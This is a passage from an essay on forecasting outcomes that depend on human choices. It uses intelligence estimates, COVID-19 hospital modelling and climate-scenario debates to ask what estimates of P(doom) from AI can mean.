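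Roosevelt waited to see how the air battle went. On 3 September he announced that he was trading the fifty ships for long leases on British bases, according to the encyclopedia entry *Destroyers‐For‐Bases Agreement*. A low estimate of Britain's chances may have delayed his help, but he did not treat the outcome as settled.

### "A serious possibility"

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate of whether the Soviet Union's satellite states would attack Yugoslavia, which had broken with Moscow three years earlier. They concluded that an attack that year was "a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, a historian on the board that approved the text, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent writes in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he gave his own estimate as about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack.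 This startled the official, because he and his staff had read the phrase as meaning something much less likely.

Kent then asked the other members of the board, all of whom had approved the wording. The lowest had been thinking of a 20% chance and the highest of 80%. They had agreed on a phrase and, without noticing, disagreed about the forecast. (The attack never came, which by itself doesn't show that any of them was wrong.)

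Kent and a colleague drew up a table that assigned probabilities to words. "Almost certain" meant about 93%, give or take 6 points, "probable" meant about 75%, give or take 12, and so on down to "almost certainly not" at about 7%. Some colleagues, whom he called the poets, thought the numbers gave language a false precision, and he gave up hope of making the table official. American intelligence agencies have since adopted a similar scale.

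Kent also distinguished facts that somebody knows, such as whether a new airfield is military, from choices that may not have been made yet. Whether a foreign government will later lengthen the runway may be something "no man alive can know", because the government may not have decided. The Yugoslav question could have been of either kind, depending on whether Moscow had already decided, and Kent held that his board had a duty to judge how likely an attack was in either case. But where the evidence could not support odds, he wanted analysts to write "possible", with no adjective, to warn readers that they might need a plan.

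Someone who dislikes P(doom) could say that AI catastrophe belongs in that last category. That is a respectable position, but a government that accepted it would not know whether to prepare for a 1% chance of catastrophe or a 50% chance, which call for very different preparations.

### Forecasting the other side

Kent described intelligence as the study of "the other man". By custom, analysts estimate what foreign governments can do and intend to do. They leave their own government's policy to the people who make it, and they leave its generals to judge whether the country's strategy will work. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of officials' judgement by the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman, opens by sketching a similar division of labour.

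The custom keeps analysts out of political fights, but it also changes what their estimates mean, because what an adversary does usually depends on what it expects its opponent to do. Moscow's willingness to see Yugoslavia attacked presumably depended in part on whether the United States would defend it. An analyst who leaves American policy out of the estimate still has to assume something about it, most naturally that current policy will continue. Kent's 65% would then have been the chance of an attack given that policy rather than an overall probability, and a president could have quickly made it obsolete by promising to defend Yugoslavia.

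Generals who assess their own side's plans have to estimate what will happen if those plans are carried out. In 1961 President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff to evaluate a plan to overthrow Fidel Castro by landing Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) recounts that they privately put its chance of success at about 30%, but in writing told him only that it had "a fair chance". The general who wrote the report thought people would understand this as "not too good", while Kennedy took it to mean that the odds were favourable. Kennedy needed to know the probability of success if he gave the order, but he never saw the 30% estimate.

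Eighteen months later, in October 1962, Kennedy faced Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the division of labour broke down. The famous estimate from that crisis puts the odds of war between one in three and even. It is usually credited to Kennedy, on the word of his aide Theodore Sorensen, but a Harvard Gazette (2007) article that quotes Sorensen attributes it to historians writing in hindsight. If Kennedy did give the figure, it included a guess about his own next move, whereas historians already knew what he had decided and were judging how easily events could have gone another way.

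Most of Kennedy's advisers wanted him to bomb the missile sites in Cuba and then invade, but he chose a naval blockade. At reunions after the Cold War, the American participants learned that the Soviet forces in Cuba had nine tactical nuclear missiles to use against an invasion, and that their commanders could fire them without asking Moscow. An invasion was therefore far more likely to start a nuclear war than anyone in Washington had realised. Any overall estimate of the chance of nuclear war in October 1962 depends largely on how likely Kennedy was to overrule his advisers.

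The Cuban missile crisis is the closest of these cases to P(doom). According to the Arms Control Association's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*, the United States could have launched about 3,000 nuclear weapons in a first exchange and the Soviet Union about 250. Two nuclear powers had never fought each other, so forecasters had no earlier wars of this kind to count. No one can check the estimate now either, because the peaceful outcome is compatible with odds of war of one in two, one in three or one in twenty.

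### How good are the numbers?

A forecaster's skill is much easier to judge from thousands of outcomes than from one. Between 2011 and 2015 the Good Judgment Project, a team in a forecasting tournament sponsored by the American intelligence agencies, recruited volunteers to give percentage forecasts on questions such as who would win Russia's presidential election or whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date. Friedman and colleagues analysed 888,328 of these forecasts, made by 1,832 people on 380 questions, to find out whether the exact percentages held information that vaguer words would lose.

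They graded each forecast with the Brier score, where lower is better. For a yes-or-no question, this is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 60% scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. Then they rounded the forecasts to match official ways of expressing uncertainty and graded them again. The coarsest version had two categories, roughly "likely" and "unlikely", which is about as much as phrases like "we assess that" convey. The next had three, for low, moderate and high confidence. The finest used the seven bands in the agencies' current scale, from "remote" to "almost certain". The table gives the median increase in error across questions.

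| Forecasters | Seven bands | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.9% | 7.3% | 22.1% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.6% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained, working in teams | 0.9% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 1.7% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

Rounding reduced accuracy in every group, most of all among the best forecasters. But rounding to seven well-defined phrases reduced it only slightly. The results are strong evidence against using "we assess that" and only modest evidence for preferring 37% to "unlikely".

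The volunteers' forecasts also counter the claim that probabilities make no sense where people are free to choose, since elections and bomb tests are human choices and the forecasts carried information about them. But they offer only limited support for P(doom). The volunteers made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed, while estimates of P(doom) look ahead by decades. Unlike Roosevelt and Kennedy, the volunteers were also spectators, who could do nothing about North Korea's bombs.

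Officials who do have some influence were overconfident in the 2025 study, which surveyed 1,894 officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO members and partner countries at four military colleges. They each judged how likely 30 to 40 statements were to be true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Across 63,130 judgements, statements given a 90% chance were true about 57% of the time, and those given a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Even when the officials claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

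Anyone who answered 50% to every question would have scored 0.25. The average official scored 0.28, and 68% of officials did worse than 0.25. The statements they thought more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of that knowledge. Friedman calculates that 96% of them would have scored better by being less certain about every answer. He also gave a random group a two-minute explanation of how overconfident earlier participants had been. This helped, since they averaged 0.274 against 0.291 for the rest, but they still did worse than if they had answered 50% throughout.

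In another experiment in the study, half the participants estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two averages should add up to 100%. Across 280 such pairs, the sum averaged 110% and exceeded 100% in 244 cases. People seem to find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false. If the same holds for AI, asking for the chance of doom will tend to produce a higher figure than asking for the chance of survival and subtracting it from 100%. Researchers could easily check this by asking the question both ways.

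These were quick answers to a survey, and more careful estimates may be better. Friedman cites an earlier study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which found that the analysts were *under*confident. But he points out that officials often have to rely on quick judgement in a crisis. The people in his survey were also more overconfident about predictions than about facts.

### Kyiv in three days

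On 2 and 3 February 2022, three weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, told members of Congress behind closed doors that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours of a full-scale invasion, with 15,000 Ukrainian and 4,000 Russian soldiers killed, according to the unnamed congressional sources in Fox News' *Gen. Milley says Kyiv could fall within 72 hours*. "Could" doesn't specify a probability, but in May Senator Angus King told a hearing that officials had explicitly said Kyiv *would* fall in three days, as the Washington Examiner's *US officials concede errors on 'will to fight' in Afghanistan and Ukraine* reports.

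U.S. intelligence agencies wrongly expected Kyiv to fall, although they had correctly predicted that Vladimir Putin would order the invasion, as PBS's *U.S. intelligence agencies review what they got wrong on Russia's invasion* notes. Evidently, dependence on human choice did not by itself make events unpredictable, since the invasion was Putin's choice. Satellite images could show his preparations, but not how determined Ukrainians were to resist.

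General Scott Berrier, who ran the Defense Intelligence Agency, said in March that he had questioned the Ukrainians' will to fight, which he called "a bad assessment on my part" (Associated Press, *U.S. misjudged Ukraine's will to fight Russia, officials admit*, 2022). At the hearing in May, he insisted that the agencies had doubted Ukraine's capacity but had never found a lack of will. Will and capacity are hard to separate, particularly when capacity depends on weapons from abroad. How long Ukraine could last depended partly on the governments making the forecast, and some of the lawmakers Milley briefed worried that Washington had been slow to help.

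Outside experts did no better. *The Russia-Ukraine War*, a study for the Washington think tank CSIS, finds their certainty as remarkable as their error. A forecast of a 60% chance that Kyiv would fall within a month would also have looked bad afterwards, but it would have given governments reason to plan for a long war as well as a short one.

### Keynes and the next war

In 1937 the economist John Maynard Keynes gave the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead as examples of true uncertainty. He wrote that there was no scientific basis for "any calculable probability whatsoever" about such things, but that the need to act compels practical people to behave as though they had done the calculation.

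Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, report one reply to Keynes and other sceptics, which is that every event is unique in some respects and similar to others in some respects, so its probability depends on which events you compare it with. Friedman and colleagues add that even if such estimates are not scientific in Keynes's sense, making them vague throws away information. Their data support this for events a few months away. Keynes's example was the price of copper twenty years ahead, and the tournament has no evidence on forecasts of that length.

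The comparison a forecaster chooses can determine the forecast. Sentinel Colorado reports that weeks before the invasion of Ukraine, someone at a private briefing asked American intelligence officials whether Volodymyr Zelenskyy was another Churchill or another Ashraf Ghani, the Afghan president who had fled Kabul the previous summer. A forecaster who compared him to Ghani would expect a quick collapse, while one who chose Churchill would expect a long fight.

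Someone forecasting a war can look up how often capitals have fallen quickly, how civilians have behaved under bombing and how accurate similar predictions have been. They can also count the enemy's aircraft, though they may miscount. No society has yet faced AI systems more capable than itself, so someone forecasting an AI catastrophe must rely on more distant comparisons, such as colonial conquests, extinct species or earlier technologies that frightened people but proved manageable. These comparisons lead to different probabilities, and there is no record of which kind works best.

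The war analogy is therefore a better reason to ask for P(doom) than to trust the answer. Churchill's ministers needed a frank estimate while they were trying to change the outcome, and the estimate helped them because the Chiefs set out what it depended on. A government facing dangerous AI needs the same kind of estimate, but its advisers will have less evidence than the Chiefs had in 1940, and even the Chiefs overestimated the German air force by a factor of two.

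## How did hospital forecasts in the COVID-19 pandemic allow for human choices?

The LessWrong commenter also compared P(doom) to asking whether a new coronavirus will overwhelm a country's hospitals. Forecasters in 2020 had far more data than the Chiefs of Staff had in 1940, but the outcome they were forecasting also depended on human choices. The number of people who need a hospital bed depends on how many others stay at home, which depends partly on how bad people expect the epidemic to get. Some modellers tried to predict what would happen, taking into account how people were likely to behave. Others made scenario projections, calculating what would follow from stated assumptions without claiming that the assumptions would hold.

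### From contacts to hospital beds

The pandemic's best-known early projections came from Imperial College London on 16 March 2020. In *Report 9*, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) simulated the populations of Great Britain and the United States person by person, using census data to place people in households, schools and workplaces. About a third of the simulated infections happened at home, a third at school or work, and a third in the wider community.

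Each contact between an infectious person and a susceptible one carries some chance of infection. The average number of people each case infects is called R. Ferguson and colleagues took R to be 2.4 at the start, when nobody was immune and everyone behaved normally, with about six and a half days between one infection and the next. A rough version of the calculation is

R = 2.4 × (share of normal contacts that remain) × (share of people still susceptible).

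If an outbreak starts with one case and almost everyone is still susceptible, the tenth round of infections comes after about nine weeks and contains about 6,300 people. If everyone cuts their contacts by a quarter, R falls from 2.4 to 1.8 and the tenth round contains about 360. If they cut them by 60%, R drops just below 1 and the outbreak shrinks. Because each round multiplies the last, a modest error in predicting behaviour soon makes the forecast of infections far too high or too low.

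The remaining steps are mostly medical. Ferguson and colleagues assumed that 4.4% of infected people would need hospital treatment and that 30% of those would need critical care, for ten days each. So if 100,000 people caught the virus every day, 4,400 would enter hospital daily and 1,320 of them would need critical care. At any time, these patients would fill about 13,200 critical care beds, and Great Britain could provide about 5,000 in an emergency.

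The forecasts account for human choices mainly through contact rates. For each measure, Ferguson and colleagues had to assume how many people would comply and how people's contacts would change. They assumed that half of households would obey a request to quarantine when one member fell ill, that contacts inside those homes would double, and that closing schools would increase contacts in the community by a quarter. They warned that the real effects would depend critically on how people responded, which was likely to vary between countries and even communities.

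### Half a million deaths, if nobody reacted

Ferguson and colleagues compared doing nothing with two policies, mitigation and suppression. Mitigation meant slowing the epidemic without stopping it, and the best version combined isolating the sick, quarantining their households and keeping people over 70 away from others. Suppression meant pushing R below 1 and keeping cases low until a vaccine arrived. Its strictest version added distancing for the whole population and closed schools and universities. The government would lift these two measures when cases fell and reimpose them when cases rose.

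| Course of action | Deaths, Great Britain | Deaths, United States | Peak demand for critical care |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 510,000 | 2.2 million | More than 30 times the supply in both countries |
| Best mitigation | About 250,000 | 1.1–1.2 million | At least 8 times emergency capacity in both countries |
| Strictest suppression, over two years | 8,700–39,000 | Similar pattern | 1,200–4,900 beds in Great Britain, just within capacity |

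The range in the last row depends on how early the government would have reimposed the restrictions. It would have had to keep them in force for roughly three-quarters of the two years.

The 510,000 deaths in the first row assume the "(unlikely) absence of any control measures or spontaneous changes in individual behaviour". Ferguson and colleagues thought it highly likely that people would change their behaviour even without orders, so they expected fewer deaths than this even if the government did nothing. The table also gives no probability for any of the three courses of action, so it does not provide an overall forecast.

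Earlier British plans had assumed half as much demand for critical care as Ferguson and colleagues estimated. They found that even the best mitigation would have overwhelmed the hospitals, and concluded that suppression was the only workable strategy. The government could use the figures to reach that conclusion without knowing how likely it was to follow the advice.

In public argument, people often left out the condition attached to the 510,000 deaths and treated the figure as a failed prediction. The report's wording made this easier, because Ferguson and colleagues wrote that they "would predict" that many deaths in an unmitigated epidemic. Some of Ferguson's earlier work had been treated similarly. *Should infectious disease modelling research be subject to ethics review?* contrasts his 2002 worst case of up to 150,000 deaths from the human form of mad cow disease with the 177 that eventually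 occurred. But his team's main estimate was a range of 50 to 50,000 future deaths, which allowed for a small toll. The range deserves criticism because it was so wide that governments could learn very little from it, but his team had not predicted 150,000 deaths.

Nobody can check the forecast of 510,000 deaths against events, because people did react. The head of Britain's statistics regulator told MPs that death certificates had named COVID-19 as the underlying cause of about 140,000 deaths by March 2022 (House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, *UK science, research and technology capability and influence in global disease outbreaks*, 2022). That is fewer than the mitigation figure and far more than the strictest suppression figure. But by then Britain had been in and out of lockdown, vaccinated most adults and faced several new variants, so what happened matched none of the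 forecast scenarios.

The first row leaves out any voluntary reaction, which also affects comparisons between rows. *The coronavirus response*, a critical study of Imperial's models, points out that they show outcomes with and without interventions. If people would have taken precautions anyway, subtracting one row from another overstates the number of lives a policy would save, because their own caution would have saved some of them.

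### A single forecast and New York's empty beds

In late March 2020, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington instead published one forecast for each American state. Its modellers fitted a curve to the deaths so far and took much of the curve's later shape from Wuhan, where strict distancing had ended the first wave. They predicted about 81,000 American deaths over four months, with a 95% range from 38,000 to 162,000.

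This forecast was conditional, though it looks like an overall one. The modellers assumed that every state without a full set of restrictions would impose one within a week, and that all states would keep theirs throughout the epidemic. The range allowed for uncertainty about the curve, but not for the possibility that a governor would refuse. In a later version, IHME still assumed that 21 jurisdictions would impose the full set, but within three weeks. By October, its researchers were comparing several possible policies instead, in Reiner, Barber and colleagues' *Modeling COVID-19 scenarios for the United States* (2020).

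New York is the most famous case of a hospital forecast that went wrong. On 22 March Governor Andrew Cuomo said that the state had 53,000 hospital beds and that "the curve suggests we could need 110,000". He ordered hospitals to plan for at least 50% more capacity. At the peak in early April, fewer than 19,000 people were in hospital with COVID-19, according to ProPublica's *How America's Hospitals Survived the First Wave of the Coronavirus*. Cuomo defended the modellers on 10 April, but by 25 May he had changed his mind and said, "They were all wrong," as quoted in *A Case Study in Model Failure?* (2020).

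One explanation is that New Yorkers changed the outcome. Mother Jones (2020) argued that the modellers had not really blundered. The Imperial projections for American deaths differed tenfold between no action and stringent action, so a fivefold fall in New York's expected peak was about what fairly strict measures would produce. Cuomo said on 24 March that infections were doubling nearly every three days (News Sniffer, *Virus Deaths Mount, but N.Y. Avoids Predicted Surge at Hospitals So Far*). At that rate, if growth stopped about eight days earlier than the modellers assumed, the peak would fall from 110,000 to 19,000, so changed behaviour could in principle account for the whole gap.

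IHME's forecast for New York is a better test of that explanation, because it had already assumed strict distancing. On 1 April its figures implied that more than 70,000 New Yorkers would be in hospital on 10 April, over four times the true number, according to Pulse Uganda's *Virus deaths mount, but New York avoids predicted surge at hospitals*, another copy of the same article. A week later IHME cut the figure to 21,000.

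Better behaviour after 1 April can explain very little of that error. On Imperial's assumptions, people took about five days to develop symptoms and another five to reach hospital, so most of those in hospital on 10 April had caught the virus before IHME made its forecast. The modellers had misjudged an epidemic already under way, for instance by overestimating how long patients outside intensive care would stay in hospital. IHME (2020) credited its revision of 5 April to "a massive infusion of new data", but announced in its headline that the figures confirmed that social distancing worked. The new data are the more convincing explanation for the change in New York's bed forecast.

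*Navigating hospitals safely through the COVID-19 epidemic tide* describes a similar error on a smaller scale, at a university hospital that based its first forecast on expert opinion and epidemics elsewhere. The hospital expected COVID-19 patients to fill 116 general beds and 47 intensive care beds, but they filled 66 and 34. Its forecasts became more precise once it could use its own admissions and discharges. Changed behaviour and mistaken medical assumptions probably both contributed to the error in New York State's figure of 110,000. Measuring how much each contributed would require rerunning the original model, first with New Yorkers' actual contacts and then with their actual hospital stays.

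### What will happen, and what would happen if

American modellers separated forecasts from scenario projections. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) set up with a university laboratory in April 2020, collected forecasts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths, mostly for the next four weeks. The Scenario Modeling Hub, which began that December, collected projections for three months to a year ahead. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) describes forecasts as attempts to predict "what will happen" and scenario projections as attempts to capture "what would happen if" certain circumstances came about.

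The Forecast Hub's organisers asked teams for overall probabilities that allowed for all possible changes in the epidemic, including changes in policy and behaviour, according to *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022). Only seven of the 28 models in the evaluation included explicit assumptions that distancing or other behaviour would change during the forecast period. Many of the rest projected recent trends forward, so even these "unconditional" forecasts usually relied on the unstated assumption that people would carry on as they were.

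That condition did limited harm to forecasts a few weeks ahead. Cramer and colleagues graded 79 weeks of forecasts of deaths with a score that penalises a predicted range both for missing the outcome and for being too wide. The Hub's combined forecast had 39% less error than a baseline that repeated the latest week's deaths. Its 95% ranges contained the true number 90% of the time, compared with 31% for the worst individual model. The combined forecast was rarely the best in a given week, but it was the only one to beat the baseline in every state and territory.

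Accuracy fell quickly as teams forecast further ahead. Forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than forecasts one week ahead. For the two teams that forecast twenty weeks ahead, the error was roughly three to four times as large as at one week. The combined forecast also tended to be too low while deaths were rising and too high while they were falling, as we would expect if modellers were slow to allow for change.

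The delay between infection and death also helped forecasters. Deaths usually came some weeks after infection, so many of the people who would die in the next fortnight had already caught the virus. Some of the Forecast Hub's success therefore came from predicting the consequences of past choices, which is much easier than predicting new choices.

In a typical round at the Scenario Modeling Hub, organisers chose two main uncertainties, such as how many people would get vaccinated and how easily a new variant would spread, and set a high and a low value for each. Four to nine teams then made projections for each of the four resulting scenarios. The organisers hoped events would fall between the high and low values.

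Howerton and colleagues could check 19 of the 28 pairs of assumed values in the public rounds, and the actual outcome fell between the two values in 14. It did so for all eight pairs about the virus or immunity, but for only six of the eleven about vaccination. In one round more people got vaccinated than either scenario assumed, and in another fewer did. Supply affected some of these numbers, but after the first months they depended largely on whether people chose to get vaccinated. Howerton and colleagues lacked the data to check the assumptions about restrictions and everyday precautions.

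However, new variants caused the most dramatic failures. In seven of the fourteen rounds, a variant that the scenarios had not included became dominant, on average 22 weeks after the projections began. Omicron made one further round obsolete before the Hub could publish it.

A scenario projection can be wrong because its assumptions failed or because the model was poor. To separate the two causes, Howerton and colleagues focused on the scenarios whose assumptions had come closest to reality and excluded the weeks after an unexpected variant took over. In the remaining weeks, the models' combined 95% ranges contained the true number of hospital admissions 80% of the time, compared with 42% for the typical individual model. The combined projections' error for admissions was 39% lower than if the teams had assumed no change, but 41% higher than that of the Forecast Hub's four-week forecasts,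 which could use more recent data.

The projections were weakest at predicting increases, which is when hospitals most need warning. They correctly identified only 24% of the periods when numbers were rising. The scenario closest to reality produced the most accurate projections in only 57% of comparisons, so less realistic scenarios sometimes gave better projections. The scenarios could still help officials choose between policies. In 2022, officials deciding whether to offer booster doses to most age groups could compare projections with and without boosters to estimate how much difference they would make.

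### Should the Omicron scenarios have had odds?

As the Omicron variant spread in December 2021, British ministers had to decide whether to add to the moderate restrictions known as Plan B. Their modelling committee, SPI-M, gave them scenarios. With Plan B alone, daily deaths might peak at anywhere from 600 to 6,000. The committee's chairs stated that the possible outcomes "cannot be given prior probabilities" (SPI-M-O (2021)).

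In *My Twitter conversation with the chairman of the Sage Covid modelling committee*, Fraser Nelson, editor of the British magazine The Spectator, recounts asking Graham Medley, who chaired SPI-M, why one prominent study had left out the possibility that Omicron was milder than the previous variant. The bank JP Morgan had adjusted that study for a milder virus and found that hospitals could cope without new restrictions. Medley answered that modellers "generally model what we are asked to model" and that decision-makers were mostly interested in situations that required a decision. Nelson questioned what use a scenario was to ministers if nobody told them how likely it was.

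Some of the criticism was unfair. Modellers at Warwick University had considered the possibility that Omicron was only a tenth as severe as its predecessor. Even at a fifth of the severity, they projected a peak of 3,000 to 9,000 daily hospital admissions in England without further measures. Freedman's *New approach needed to avoid Covid data disputes and modelling misunderstanding* defended the scenarios as a way to compare restrictions and blamed newspapers for treating the top of a range as a prediction, with headlines such as "Scientists warn infections could hit 2 million a day". But he also wanted the media to report whether scientists thought an outcome was highly likely or possible but unlikely, and to give a probability, such as 10%, where they could.

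Daily deaths peaked at about 285, less than half the lowest figure in the range. When MPs questioned Medley the following March, he gave three reasons for withholding probabilities. Modellers did not yet know how dangerous the variant was, though with more time they might have asked experts to put odds on it. They also did not know what the government would do. Medley told the MPs, "We do not know what you are going to vote for." Finally, they did not know how the public would react. He gave the example of July 2021, when infections fell faster over three days than in any lockdown, which nobody had foreseen. They apparently fell because so many people were getting alerts about contact with a case.

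Greg Clark, who chaired the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, asked whether the modellers had left policymakers "in the lurch" by not saying which outcomes were likely. Ministers needed that judgement to decide anything, and if the experts would not guess, somebody less qualified would. Medley replied that the experts' guesses might be only 10% better than other people's. He also feared that ministers would fix on whichever scenario the modellers called most likely and forget the others. In September his committee had named a most likely scenario and been wrong. Camilla Holten-Møller, who led the Danish modelling group, said that her team had also tried this once, been wrong, and would rather not do it again.

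Medley had good reason not to assign probabilities to government policy, because ministers were choosing it themselves and, like the War Cabinet in 1940, needed to know what would follow from each option. But that reason doesn't apply to the severity of the virus or the public's reaction to each option, since ministers could not choose these and any decision depended on some estimate of both. Two wrong guesses, one in each country, are also very little evidence that experts cannot estimate such things, because even a well-calibrated forecaster who calls something 60% likely should be wrong two times in five.

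Although the modellers declined to predict behaviour, their scenarios still assumed that people would not become more cautious in response to the danger than they had been under similar measures before. According to Medley, when Plan B came in, people changed their behaviour about as much as in a lockdown. This was one reason deaths fell below the whole range, along with faster boosters and a shorter time between infections than the modellers had assumed. Danish modellers, who built expected changes in activity into their scenarios, came closer. A reader who took the British range to cover everything that might happen was in effect giving extra voluntary caution a probability of zero, although the modellers had avoided giving it a probability at all.

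### From four weeks to several decades

The Forecast Hub's teams produced useful probabilities for outcomes that depended on human choices, but they had two advantages. Most people behave much the same from one week to the next, so recent data were a fair guide to their behaviour. Modellers also saw the outcomes soon enough to learn from their mistakes. *Supporting COVID-19 policy-making with a predictive epidemiological multi-model warning system* describes a team that badly underestimated demand for intensive care one week in October. The team adjusted its models and, in its next forecast, warned that COVID-19 patients would probably fill a third of all intensive care beds within two to three weeks.

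Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither advantage. Most of their estimates cover decades, during which governments, companies and public opinion could change many times, and they have no weekly data to check their forecasts against. If humans went extinct, nobody would be left to use the result to improve later forecasts. Their task is closer to that of the Scenario Modeling Hub, whose assumptions lasted 22 weeks on average before an unexpected variant invalidated them.

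Scenarios are also harder to build for AI. Ferguson and colleagues could use data on the virus to estimate what a lockdown would do, without predicting whether Britain would impose one. Nobody has measured anything comparable to R for advanced AI. Researchers disagree about what a two-year pause by the leading developers would do almost as much as they disagree about whether such a pause will happen.

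## Should climate scientists put probabilities on human choices?

Climate scientists argued over whether to put odds on their scenarios two decades before British pandemic modellers declined to do so for Omicron. Future warming depends on how much carbon dioxide people emit, which depends on decisions about energy, land and technology that people have yet to make. Some researchers thought experts should estimate the odds of those decisions anyway, while others thought any such odds would mislead.

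### Forty scenarios and no odds

In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100. The scenarios vary in their assumptions about population, economic growth and technology, but none includes policies aimed at limiting climate change. The IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* describes them as "neither predictions nor forecasts", because the systems that drive emissions are either inherently unpredictable or poorly understood. The IPCC declined to name a most likely scenario or to give any of them a probability.

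The following year the IPCC used these scenarios to project warming of between 1.4°C and 5.8°C from 1990 to 2100. Governments would need very different policies for the two ends of that range, but they had no indication of how likely either was.

The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* that May, arguing in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (Schneider, 2001) that governments had to know how likely serious warming was before they could decide what to do about it. If experts gave no odds, policymakers would supply their own implicit ones, with less knowledge. He wanted experts to estimate what could happen and how likely it was, and officials to judge which risks were acceptable.

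Grübler and Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied in July with *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001). They argued that social choices are not random natural quantities, so probabilities borrowed from natural science would mislead. Nobody can rerun the century to count how often governments tax carbon, the way hydrologists can count a river's past floods. Grübler and Nakicenovic wanted researchers to study all the potential outcomes and not try to guess which was most likely.

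Taken as a claim about counting, their reply proves too much, since it would rule out a credence in anything that happens only once. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) gives a better version of it. On this version, experts disagree about which models to use, what values to put in them and how the parts interact, so a probability elicited from those experts may misrepresent how little they know. The same report also sharpens Schneider's case. Experts can use established techniques to control well-known biases in judgement, and policymakers who guess for themselves do without them. (Greg Clark made much the same complaint to Graham Medley in 2022.)

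### Equal odds by default

Schneider's prediction came true that July. In *Interpretation of High Projections for Global-Mean Warming*, Wigley and Raper (2001) set out to express the IPCC's warming range in terms of probability. They quoted the IPCC's statement that no scenario was most likely and "therefore" assumed that all 35 scenarios they used were equally likely. They combined these with estimates of four physical uncertainties, the most important being how much the planet eventually warms when carbon dioxide doubles, and ran a simple climate model 109,375 times. They found a 90% chance of warming between 1.7°C and 4.9°C, and a 0.6% chance of more than 5.8°C.

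But declining to name a likeliest scenario doesn't imply that all are equally likely, and Webster (2003) pointed out that the IPCC had never intended the scenarios to be used that way. Equal weights also give more probability to the stories that the modellers happened to write more versions of. If three of ten scenarios involve heavy use of coal, equal weights give heavy coal use a 30% chance. Adding two more versions of the same story raises the chance to five in twelve, or about 42%, without any new evidence about coal. Wigley and Raper acknowledged that their assumption of equal likelihood needed further investigation.

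Their probabilities, including the 0.6%, were also conditional on the absence of climate policy, which they did not expect to last. They thought governments would probably start cutting emissions quickly if warming were rapid and the expected damage followed, so they doubted the condition would hold in the cases where warming was worst.

The American government later did something similar when it calculated the social cost of carbon, the damage in dollars from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. *The Social Cost of Carbon* (Rennert, Prest and colleagues, 2021) reports that officials took five scenarios from a modelling exercise and gave them equal probability, although the modellers had attached no probabilities to them. Only one of the five included future climate policy, so the calculation implied a one-in-five chance of any such policy, which no expert had proposed.

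### When people react to the prediction

Dessai and Hulme (2004), in *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, raised a difficulty separate from Grübler and Nakicenovic's objection, which is that people can respond to forecasts about their own behaviour. Unlike a river, which a flood forecast does not affect, a government may cut emissions because a climate forecast alarmed it. Anyone who wants to predict emissions must therefore also predict how people will respond to predictions. Dessai and Hulme called such behaviour "largely intractable" for forecasters.

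They thought the "jury is still out" on whether probabilities were useful, and that the answer depended on the purpose of the analysis, the period it covered and the training of the analyst. They suggested combining scenarios with conditional probabilities. Researchers could treat each possible emissions path as a scenario and give the probability of various amounts of warming on that path. In the notation used earlier for P(doom), this means giving P(D | a) for each course of action without assigning P(a).

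This division of labour makes sense for diplomats negotiating over emissions, since they are helping to choose *a*. It is less useful to a harbour authority deciding how high to build a sea wall. The authority has almost no influence over the world's emissions and has to build for whatever happens, so it will end up assigning its own probabilities to *a*.

### How a worst case became "business as usual"

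The most prominent scenario of the next decade was RCP8.5, a pathway of very high emissions named for the extra heating it reaches in 2100, 8.5 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. Researchers developed it as a high-end case, but many scientists and journalists described it as business as usual, according to a Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium briefing (2021). People take that phrase to mean what will happen unless somebody makes a special effort, and can easily come to read it as what will probably happen.

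In *Emissions* (January 2020), Hausfather and Peters asked their colleagues to stop presenting the worst-case scenario, RCP8.5, as the most likely outcome. It required roughly a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100, while clean energy was getting cheaper. They thought more realistic baselines would lead to better policy.

The climatologist Michael Mann replied to Hausfather and Peters the same day with a play on their title, *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020). He noted that Hausfather had already argued that business as usual would probably bring only about 3°C of warming, rather than the 3–5°C usually cited from earlier IPCC projections. Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was happy to drop the phrase but found the point "just not very substantive". Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020), in *Reply to Hausfather and Peters*, insisted that RCP8.5 was "neither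 problematic nor misleading". They had found that the scenario's total emissions since 2005 were within about 1% of actual emissions.

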